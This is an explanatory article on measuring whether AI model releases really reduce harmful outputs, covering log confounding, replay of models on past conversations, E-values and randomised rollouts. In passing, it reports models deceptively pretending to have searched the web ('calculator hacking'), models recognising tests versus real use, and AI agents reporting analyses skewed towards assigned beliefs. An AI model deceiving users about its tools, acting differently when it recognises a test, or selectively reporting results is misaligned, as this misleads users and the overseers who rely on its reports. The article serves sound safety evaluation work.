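| Harmful replies to the same messages | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 240 | 180 |
| New model | 187 | 140 |

The filter removes 25% of harmful replies from either model, and the training removes 22%, barely more than the safety team's minimum of 20%. If we treat the counts as independent, the interval for the training's effect runs from about 3% to 38%. The developer can narrow it by regenerating each reply several times, which averages out the randomness in the model's wording but not the chance variation in which messages users sent.

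### OpenAI's test of replay

Williams and colleagues tested replay, which they call *deployment simulation*, against real releases at OpenAI. They sampled user messages from a recent deployment and kept each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*). The model about to be released then wrote the next reply. Automated graders labelled only that reply, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour ranging from disallowed sexual content to lying about tools. After the release, the same graders labelled real traffic so the team could check its forecasts from the replays. Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer.

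The replay was meant to forecast misbehaviour rates before a release, but its errors also show how far a replayed rate can be from the real one. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, got only 7 right. Thirteen cases are not many, but the result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's mental health figures, which rely on fixed test sets that OpenAI also built around its earlier models' failures.

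Replay did less well against the naive forecast that nothing would change. The team had registered the prediction that replay would beat this forecast on GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly moved, which makes "no change" hard to beat. Replay did better than difficult prompts, but the p-value for that comparison rose from 0.006 to 0.047 when the team corrected mistakes it had found after seeing the results. Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this result as confirmatory.

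Replay made its worst error on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate in real use had been 11.0. A developer who compared the new model's replay with the old model's log would have reported an 85% fall, when the real rate had tripled. Replaying both models through the same system is safer, because a flaw that affects both equally then cancels out.

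Williams and colleagues traced such errors to a mismatch between the replay system and real use, and to a shift in traffic. They measured the mismatch by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. They measured the shift by replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own. The mismatch contributed more than the shift to the largest errors. The team suspects that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used for live traffic, and says it has since fixed this. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

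That second comparison is close to a direct measurement of confounding, since it keeps the model and the system fixed and changes only the conversations. A factor of 2.5 could fully explain the example log's adjusted fall, but not OpenAI's 65%, which would require a factor of 2.86. However, 2.5 is the largest of 20 noisy values, and chance inflates the largest value in such a set. It may also include some effect of changing the model, as well as confounding, because a prefix can contain the earlier model's own replies.

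The choice of dates also affects the size of the shift. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from 12 to 26 March. Rates often changed so much within a single deployment that the team concluded it might have done better to use only the most recent traffic. An estimate of a release's effect should likewise compare the weeks just before and after it.

### Whether models recognise a replay

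Replay would lose much of its value if models treated it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. In its private reasoning, the model considered how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of alignment tests.

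Those replays were of ordinary chats. Coding agents are harder to replay because they run commands whose results depend on files and servers that have since changed. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the results. In one experiment, a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, after the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services.

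OpenAI has since used the method to compare two models directly. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models started from the same tasks, a change in what employees asked for cannot explain the difference, but the simulated tools might. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in these tools can reveal that a task is artificial, and Astra may notice them more often than Sol. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict. In a study described on the same page, models that reasoned a lot about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

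Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. 95% of the estimated rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in ChatGPT. Errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most connected with agents, which the old chats hardly cover. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, comparisons on WildChat identified the better of two OpenAI models only 64% of the time. An outsider can therefore show that one model does better on these conversations, but can't reliably show that it does better in current use.

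### How far production and replay disagree

For a closer comparison, an appendix to Williams and colleagues' paper covers nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases. It lists the rates in live traffic (production) before and after each release, along with two replayed rates. The second replayed rate is the new model's rate on the old model's conversations, since it matches the forecasts elsewhere in the paper. The first is almost certainly the old model's rate on those same conversations. It cannot be the forecast from the previous release, because the numbers differ. For example, the forecast for hate from GPT-5.1 was 20.2 per 100,000 replies, but the first replayed rate is 37.9. If this reading is right, the change between the replayed rates holds traffic fixed, while the change in production does not.

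When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, hateful outputs in production rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, a factor of 3.3. Under replay they rose from 12.2 to 20.2, a factor of 1.7. The new model therefore looked worse in production than under replay, with a factor of increase 2.0 times as large. Williams and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, but readers can calculate it for every row of their table.

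| Production change divided by replay change | GPT-5 to 5.1 | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | about 10 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.6 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 2.0 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 1.6 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Violence | 0.81 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| Sexual content | 0.69 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
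| Self-harm | 0.92 | 5.1 | 0.83 |

In the typical row, the changes in production and under replay differ by a factor of 1.4 in one direction or the other. Six of the 27 gaps exceed 2.14, the factor by which a filter or other simultaneous change would have to cut harm to explain the example log. Four exceed 2.86, the equivalent for OpenAI's 65% fall. But all six make the new model look worse in production than under replay, so they would hide an improvement rather than create a false one. A gap would have to be below 0.47 to create a false fall as large as the log's. The lowest is 0.58, for extremism, where the rates are only one or two per 100,000.

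One fall in production was almost the same size as the log's. Hateful outputs dropped from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, a factor of 2.13, which has an E-value of 3.7. When both models were replayed on the same conversations, the rate fell only from 37.9 to 27.6, or by 27%. On what appear to be its own conversations, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 14.3. So with the model held fixed, the change in conversations nearly halved the rate, and it accounts for more of the fall than the change of model does. The two factors multiply to more than 2.13 because replay understated GPT-5.2's real rate. A developer who saw only the log would have been right that the new model was better, but would have reported a 53% improvement instead of 27%.

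In the same comparison for violent wrongdoing, the rate rose from 6.2 to 26.2 per 100,000, a factor of 4.2, with GPT-5.2 held fixed. Unless the two replays differed in some other way, a change in traffic alone can shift a rate by more than the factor of 2.86 needed to explain OpenAI's claim, although here the shift was towards more harm.

Each of these gaps combines the shift in traffic with faults in the replay system, the effects of the models' own earlier replies, changes to system prompts during the deployment, and chance, so none is a clean estimate of confounding. Chance is a serious problem in some rows. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and GPT-5's production rate for extremism, 0.1 per 100,000, is below that. The self-harm gap of 5.1 depends on a replayed rate of 1.3 per 100,000, which would be two or three replies in a sample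 of 200,000. The nine categories also share the same traffic, so they provide far fewer than 27 independent observations. All of the gaps come from general updates to one company's reasoning models, and traffic may shift differently when the company advertises a release as safer.

### When the outcome depends on the user

A fixed grader can score a replayed reply because the label depends only on the text. If the outcome is the user's reaction, such as a rating or a later crisis, replay is not enough, because the developer cannot observe how the same user would have reacted to the replayed reply. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) sets out what else a developer needs.

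They consider three sources: a large log, a simulator that replays models on stored inputs, and a small experiment that assigns models at random. In the log, something hidden about users affects both which model they use and how they judge its output. Comparing only identical replies to identical messages doesn't remove this bias, because the people behind the messages still differ. In the experiment, hidden traits are unrelated to the model, and therefore also unrelated to the reply once the message is fixed. Averaging outcomes there gives a fair score for each combination of message and reply. The main theorem combines these scores with replay:

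value of a model for a message = average score of the replies that the model gives to that message

For an invented example, take distressed users who may feel worse after a conversation. Replay finds that the old model gives a curt refusal 60% of the time and a supportive reply 40% of the time, while the new model gives them 20% and 80% of the time. In the experiment, 30% of users feel worse after a curt refusal and 10% after a supportive reply. The two models' values are then:

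old model: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

new model: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The training lowers the rate by 36%. Suppose the users in the later part of the log happened to be less fragile, so that only 24% feel worse after a curt refusal and 8% after a supportive reply. The logged rate for the new model would be 11.2%, a fall of 49%.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
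- Replay produces the same mix of replies as live use, and every kind of reply it produces also occurs in the experiment.
- The outcome has the same meaning in every source, and people react in the same way to the same reply.
- Once the message and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no effect on the reply.
- The messages in the experiment represent the population that the claim is about.

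Logged data can make the estimate more precise, but no amount of it can replace the experiment. In a test on news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis measured how much quality a developer would lose by choosing models with each method. With 20 randomised scores, adding 2,000 logged scores reduced the loss from 0.0170 to 0.0128 under the best method, but two other ways of combining the data increased it to 0.0200 and 0.0330. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the log (0.0121 against 0.0128). They built both datasets by resampling stored summaries, so this is a demonstration rather than a field test.

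The theorem is also limited to models that took part in the experiment. For those models, the experiment already gives an unbiased average without replay. Replay adds precision and gives separate values for different kinds of message.

The fourth assumption fails in conversations with several turns. When a model refuses, determined users rephrase the request and casual ones leave, so later replies depend on the user's persistence as well as on the model and the opening message. Williams and colleagues avoid this by regenerating a single reply with the whole history fixed, although the old model helped to write that history. In preliminary experiments, they saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

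Replay is most likely to be wrong about harms that build up gradually. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 replies per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's production rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. A change in users or a fault in the replay system could also have caused this error. Still, OpenAI's 80% claim is about emotional reliance, so it needs evidence from whole conversations.

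### Randomised rollouts

A developer can get randomised evidence by keeping a random share of users on the old model for a week or two after the release, while applying every other change to everyone. News, seasons, filters and graders are then the same for both groups. If the company is releasing the model gradually anyway, choosing the early users at random doesn't keep anyone on the old model longer than planned. A rollout that starts with paying customers or one country doesn't give comparable groups, because those users differ from the rest.

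The required sample is modest unless the harm is very rare. At the example log's adjusted rates of 0.30% and 0.14%, about 14,000 conversations per version give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Showing that the fall exceeds 20% takes about 28,000. Both numbers double if clustering within users doubles the variance. But detecting a drop like the one in hateful outputs, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, takes roughly 107,000 replies per version, which helps to explain why OpenAI's A/B results for sensitive conversations were noisy.

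Even with random assignment, each group's rate of harmful outputs can depend partly on what happens in the other group. For example, if someone assigned the new model finds a jailbreak and posts it online, people assigned the old model will try it too.

A rollout compares two whole versions of a model, so attributing a difference to one training change requires an earlier test in which only that change differs. Some companies may already run such tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments independently and then combines them into one update. The effects of these adjustments may not add up, so the combined version also needs its own test.

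### Negative controls

A developer with no old model to run and no experiment can still look for confounding with a *negative control*, an outcome that the suspected confounder would affect but the treatment should not. If this outcome also changes, something other than the treatment is affecting it.

In a well-known example, *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) compared deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated older people. The vaccinated had 0.56 times the risk of death during the influenza season, but 0.39 times the risk before it, when the vaccine could hardly have helped. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get the vaccine, and this alone could account for the apparent benefit.

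For a safety log, the control could be a kind of harm that the training didn't target. Suppose the 300 harmful outputs expected in the example log included 200 of a targeted kind, of which 60 were recorded, and 100 of an untargeted kind, of which 80 were recorded. Targeted harms then fell to 0.30 of the expected number, and untargeted harms to 0.80. If the hidden factor affects both kinds equally, the ratio due to the training is 0.30 divided by 0.80, or 0.375. With counts this small, the interval for the 0.80 would include 1, so the correction is uncertain.

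The method depends on choosing the control well. If safety training makes a model more cautious in general, which it may, the untargeted harms also fall because of the training, and the division removes a real benefit. If a filter that blocks only the targeted harms is introduced at the same time as the training, the control doesn't change, and the filter's effect is wrongly attributed to the training. Where possible, replaying the old model on both periods' opening messages is a better control, because the training cannot have altered the old model.

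### Calibrate against experiments that have already been run

In online advertising, estimates from logged data can be far too high even when the logs are detailed. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook from logged data, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. The median campaign raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5% in the experiments, but the median estimate from the logs was 24% with a machine-learning adjustment and 64% with a matching method.

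Dividing these medians gives a rough estimate of the remaining confounding, a factor of about 1.2 (1.24/1.05) for machine learning and 1.6 (1.64/1.05) for matching. Both are smaller than the example log's 2.14, but they are medians, so many campaigns did worse, and the example log adjusts for one covariate instead of thousands. The numbers don't apply directly to model releases, because Facebook deliberately shows adverts to people who are likely to respond, while nobody selects conversations for a new model. They do show that confounding can remain even after adjusting for many covariates.

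Researchers can also use a known result to estimate how strong the hidden factors are. Lin and colleagues do this in their study of language models that face an unfamiliar mix of texts. They used GPT-4.1's results on a public set of competition maths problems to predict its score on altered versions of the problems, and compared the prediction with its actual score. The standard adjustment was too optimistic. In the omitted-variable formula, the bias equals the strength of the hidden factors multiplied by a scale factor from the data, so the strength can be calculated once the bias is known. The hidden factors were much stronger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers.

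Several of the text models used for the adjustment barely distinguished the original problems from the ones with altered logic. So if a classifier can't separate one period's conversations from another's, a developer should not conclude that the two sets are equally risky.

The same calculation works for a safety log if the developer has run a randomised test for at least one release. Suppose the test found that the new model in the example log prevented 1.4 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, while the regression estimated 1.82. The regression's bias is then 0.42 per 1,000. Leaving out a hidden factor exactly as strong as topic would produce a bias of 0.79, so the hidden factors were about half as strong as topic. For the next release, the developer could use this estimate of strength instead of guessing, and compare it with the multiple of topic's strength that would overturn the new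 result (2.3 in this log).

One release is a weak basis for such a calibration, because the next shift in traffic may be larger or in the opposite direction. In Williams and colleagues' figures, with the model held fixed, switching from GPT-5's conversations to GPT-5.1's nearly doubled the rate of hateful outputs, and switching from GPT-5.1's to GPT-5.2's nearly halved it.

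## Report the result and check someone else's analysis

The choice of method depends mainly on what data the analyst has. An analyst with only a press release can calculate an E-value from its percentages, but matching conversations or comparing a hidden factor with recorded ones requires the developer's log.

| Data available | Question | Method | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates only | Could a change in users or topics explain the fall? | E-value, with a table of unequal pairs | E-values for the estimate and for the interval limit nearest no effect |
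| Published rates, with another change on the same day | Could the other change explain it? | Division by the other change's own effect | Share of harmful outputs that the other change would have to remove |
| Individual conversations with covariates | How strong must a hidden factor be, compared with recorded ones? | Omitted-variable bounds with benchmarking | Robustness value, extreme scenario, multiple of a named covariate |
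| Matched conversations | How unequal could the odds of treatment be within a pair? | Rosenbaum bounds | Γ at which the worst-case p-value reaches 5%, number of discordant pairs |
| Many models, some with the training change | Does this kind of training work in general? | Regression or matching with the model version as the unit | Number of versions, robustness value corrected for grouping |
| An old model that still runs | How strong is the confounding? | Replay or a randomised rollout | Both models' rates on the same or randomly assigned conversations |

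A developer who can still run the old model should start with the last row, because replay measures part of the confounding instead of setting a threshold for it.

The choice also depends on what the analyst knows about the suspected factor. Ding and colleagues distinguish five cases: nobody has identified the factor, the analyst knows of it but can't measure it, the data contain a proxy for it, another data set has information about it, or the analyst has measured it for part of the sample. A threshold such as the E-value suits the first case. In the others, the analyst often has some evidence of the factor's strength to compare with the threshold. A safety team can often measure the factor for part of its sample. Staff could read a few thousand of the example log's conversations and label what each user wanted, which would show how much the mix of intentions changed. A random sample would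 contain few harmful outputs, so they would also have to label all 540 in the log to estimate the link between intention and harm.

Ding and colleagues also describe the *G-value*, which needs only an estimate and its interval. It is the distance from "no effect" to the nearer end of the interval. In the example log's regression, that distance is 1.4 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, about 1.8 times the bias that adjusting for topic removed.

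Sometimes a new model reaches one part of a product before another, such as the app on release day and the programming interface a month later. The analyst can then subtract the change in the interface's harmful-output rate from the change in the app's, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This removes the effect of any confounder that shifts both rates by the same amount. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) extends the omitted-variable bounds to this design and uses the period before the treatment to judge how large the remaining bias could be. Suppose the app's rate fell by 1.8 per 1,000 relative to the interface's after the release, but had already fallen by 0.4 relative to it in the month before, when both ran the old model. The bias would have to be 4.5 times as large as that earlier drift to explain the fall after the release.

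### Four thresholds from one log

The table collects the example log's answers.

| Scale | Brings the estimate to no effect | Brings the interval limit to no effect | Shrinks the estimated fall to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | 3.71 | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| Robustness value | 1.75% | 1.31% | 1.09% |
| Γ | 2.22 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Simultaneous change (factor by which it cuts harm) | 2.14 | 1.77 | 1.71 |

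The one-sided p-value reaches 5% at a Γ of 1.86, so that Γ belongs beside the interval's E-value of 2.93, not the estimate's E-value of 3.71.

These thresholds differ because each method measures strength in its own units and makes its own assumption about the two links. The E-value and the robustness value both treat the two links as equally strong, but on different scales. Γ limits only the link with model version, and the figure for a simultaneous change limits only the link with harm. As Diegert and colleagues point out, each definition of a hidden variable's importance leads to a different robustness check.

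It helps to describe the same hidden factors on every scale. Each factor in the next table would by itself account for the entire estimated fall in harmful outputs in the log.

| Hidden factor | Treatment ratio | Outcome ratio | Γ | R² with model version | R² with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait in all earlier conversations and 27% of later ones | 3.7 | 3.7 | unlimited | 57% | 0.02% |
| Trait in 7.9% of earlier conversations and 2.1% of later ones | 3.7 | 29 | 4.0 | 1.75% | 1.75% |
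| Trait in 10% of earlier conversations and 4.7% of later ones, including every harmful one | 2.1 | unlimited | 2.3 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Filter that starts on release day | unlimited | 2.1 | unlimited | 100% | no value |

The same factor can look weak in one column and extreme in another, so it makes no sense to say that the log scores well on the E-value and badly on the robustness value. It is more useful to ask which of these factors could plausibly exist. The filter is the most plausible, since companies often introduce safeguards along with a new model.

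### A model report for the example log

A good report lists each hidden cause with how strong it would have to be, the evidence on how strong it is, and the conclusion from comparing the two. The following paragraph does this for the example log, using the invented replay results in which a filter started on release day.

> After the release, harmful outputs fell from 400 to 140 per 100,000 conversations. Adjusting for topic leaves a fall of 53% (95% interval 43% to 61%). We considered three other explanations. First, users may have changed in ways that the topic label misses. A hidden trait would need risk ratios of 3.71 with both model version and harm to explain the estimate, or 2.93 to bring the interval to no effect. When we ran the old model on the later opening messages, it produced 240 harmful replies instead of the 300 we expected from topic alone, so such changes account for a factor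 of 1.25. Second, a new filter started on the same day. It would have to remove 53% of harmful outputs to explain the whole adjusted fall, but it removed 25% in replay. Third, the grader may miss more of the new model's harmful outputs than of the old model's. We have not tested this. With the filter on, the old model produced 180 harmful replies to these messages and the new one produced 140. This fall of 22% (3% to 38%) is our best estimate of the new model's own effect, but there would be no fall if the grader missed 22% of the new model's harmful outputs. The comparison covers one training run of each version.

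Harmful outputs fell by 160 from the topic-adjusted figure of 300. By this account, the hidden change in traffic explains 60 of them, the filter 60 and the new model only 40. The headline should report a 22% reduction, not 65% or 53%, with the caveat about the grader beside it. A developer who couldn't run the old model could conclude only that harmful outputs became rarer after the release, because they couldn't use the log to separate the effect of the training from that of a filter that removes half of harmful outputs.

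For regression results, *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* proposes a minimal table with the estimate, standard error, confidence interval, robustness value and extreme robustness value. Its example is a negative effect of minimum wages in 2007, with an estimate of −0.0366, an interval from −0.0572 to −0.0160, a robustness value of 4.38% and an extreme robustness value of 0.20%. The paper concludes that neither value quickly rules out problematic confounding, and then compares hidden factors with recorded ones. A hidden factor comparable to any of the recorded covariates would not overturn the result if the errors it causes in the two predictions are only moderately correlated (0.3), but one comparable to region, median income or race might if those errors are perfectly correlated.

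### Errors that a reader can detect

Most reporting errors leave a sign in the published text.

| Error | Sign | What it would look like for the example log |
|---|---|---|
| E-value from an unadjusted estimate | The raw rates alone reproduce it | 5.16 instead of 3.71 |
| E-value from the wrong end of the interval | The limit's E-value is higher than the estimate's | 4.63 instead of 2.93 |
| Threshold called "large" without comparison | The author names no likely confounder and no measured covariate | "An E-value of 3.71 indicates high robustness" |
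| Strengths compared across scales | A risk ratio stands against an R² or a Γ | 3.71 against topic's 1.27% |
| Method picked after seeing the result | One flattering figure, and no plan dated before the results | "350 times as strong as language" |
| Measurement change treated as confounding | The grader, policy or detector changed between the periods | An E-value offered as protection against a new grading rule |

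Two papers on cannabis and birth defects call thresholds large without saying compared with what. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey* uses the same cut-off of 1.25 as the cannabis study of testicular cancer. It also gives the E-value for smoking and lung cancer as 9, but 9 is the risk ratio that Cornfield and colleagues used, and the corresponding E-value is about 17.5. *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns* reasons that because half of its minimum E-values were in the "high range", uncontrolled confounding is not a major issue.

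A new grading rule calls for regrading, because an E-value calculated from the old labels describes a fall that may not have happened.

### An impossible E-value in a heart study

*Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (Patra, 2026) uses data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in New England. Patra estimated that the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease was 14.11% at average systolic blood pressure and would be 10.71% if blood pressure were 20 mmHg lower. The risk ratio is 1.317, which gives an E-value of 1.96. Patra reports an E-value of 2.18 for the lower bound of the confidence interval.

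The second figure cannot be the E-value for the confidence limit nearest no effect. An E-value rises as the risk ratio moves away from 1, and that limit is always closer to 1 than the estimate is, so its E-value must be lower than the estimate's.

Patra seems to have used the wrong limit of the interval, the one furthest from no effect. The interval for the fall in risk runs from 2.64 to 4.14 percentage points. Subtracting 4.14 from 14.11 leaves a risk of 9.97%, which gives a ratio of 1.415 and an E-value of 2.18. The same calculation, with the 4.14 scaled down in proportion, reproduces the paper's values of 1.88 and 1.62 for reductions of 15 and 10 mmHg. Using 2.64 instead gives a ratio of 1.230 and an E-value of about 1.76, if we treat the 14.11% as exact. The correction matters because the paper takes values above 2.0 for the limit as a sign of high robustness, and only the 2.18 met that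 standard.

Patra also writes that the E-value exceeds the confounding strength of every measured covariate, and cites R² values such as 0.108 and 0.043 for age. The E-value would exceed these whatever the data, because an E-value is at least 1 and an R² is at most 1. Some covariates look stronger on a scale closer to the E-value's. In the paper's baseline table, 36 of 102 people with diabetes developed heart disease, compared with 538 of 3,674 people without diabetes, a risk ratio of 2.4. The odds ratio for age is 1.063 per year, which compounds to about 3.4 over 20 years. These figures describe only each covariate's link with disease, and the diabetes ratio is not adjusted for age, so they don't prove that a similar hidden factor would overturn the result. But they leave no basis for claiming that the E-value exceeds the strength of every measured covariate.

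*Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* reports a correct pair, with 1.69 for an association with pain-related limitations and 1.39 for the interval limit closest to no effect.

### How published studies use E-values

Blum and colleagues' survey of 87 papers suggests that authors' conclusions about confounding are only weakly related to the size of their E-values. The median E-value was 1.82 for the 348 where authors thought confounding unlikely to affect the results, 1.88 for the 43 where they thought it likely, and 2.02 for the 125 where they did not comment. Authors acknowledged a likely threat to their conclusions in 14 papers, but named a possible confounder in only seven of them.

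The E-values for confidence intervals look a little better. VanderWeele and Mathur note that the median was 1.49 in studies whose authors dismissed confounding and 1.28 in the others, though nobody tested the difference. But at least a quarter of the studies in the first group had an interval E-value of 1, meaning that the confidence interval was already consistent with no effect.

VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect selective reporting. The interval E-values in the survey appear somewhat larger than those calculated in another study across whole fields, whether or not the original papers had reported any. We would expect this pattern if researchers include a sensitivity analysis mainly when it makes the result look robust. Better reporting of published E-values would not stop this, so VanderWeele and Mathur also want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational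 study of causes.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can already calculate E-values. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models summaries of four published health studies and asked for 11 E-values. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched every published value, while DeepSeek V3's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. The prompts did not include the formula, and the version printed in the paper is wrong for ratios below 1 because it doesn't invert them. For a ratio of 0.82, it gives 1.20 instead of the correct 1.74, which the three accurate models found.

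The models also rated how likely hidden confounding was to explain each result, using "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. The other three answered "unlikely" for the largest E-value, 4.25, and mostly "highly likely" for those below 1.4. Xiang and colleagues count it as a success that these ratings followed the size of the E-value. But a rating based only on size repeats the error of calling a threshold large without comparing it to anything, and the study had no independent measure of the confounding to check the ratings against. The study also left out confidence intervals. The models did suggest sensible hidden factors, such as workplace dust in a study of smoking and lung disease, so they may be more useful for listing confounders than for dismissing them.

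A whole analysis leaves more room for error than a single formula. In *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote and ran causal analyses of synthetic data with known reference answers. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% failed: 40 gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and 26 gave no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%. The benchmark does not cover robustness analysis, but a sensitivity analysis can't fix an estimate that is wrong to begin with.

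*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow at Netflix in which an agent checks the balance of the covariates and reruns the analysis with different settings, while a person writes the plan and judges the assumptions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone ran a defensible regression of customer retention on the use of a new kind of entertainment. Within the workflow, the same model produced an estimate only 25% as large, after the workflow flagged that most customers had almost no chance of being early adopters and excluded those with extreme probabilities. The true effect is unknown, and the smaller estimate describes a narrower group of customers, so the gap between the estimates can't be attributed entirely to error. The exclusions address only recorded differences between customers, so hidden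 ones would still need a sensitivity analysis.

Cheap analysis also makes it easier to pick a method after seeing the result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one, for about $1.68. The agents' conclusions leaned towards their assigned beliefs, and the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link. Yet 86% of the reports passed a review by another AI model, and a majority of expert reviewers found no major error in 31 of 40 sampled reports.

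The wording of a conclusion can mislead even when the estimates are sound. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), an instruction to look for results that supported a hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates but reversed one agent's verdict. Readers should check that the stated conclusion follows from the numbers.

Miao and colleagues propose reporting an *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. A safety team can also limit its own choices by recording the method, the covariates and the benchmark before anyone sees the harmful-output rates.
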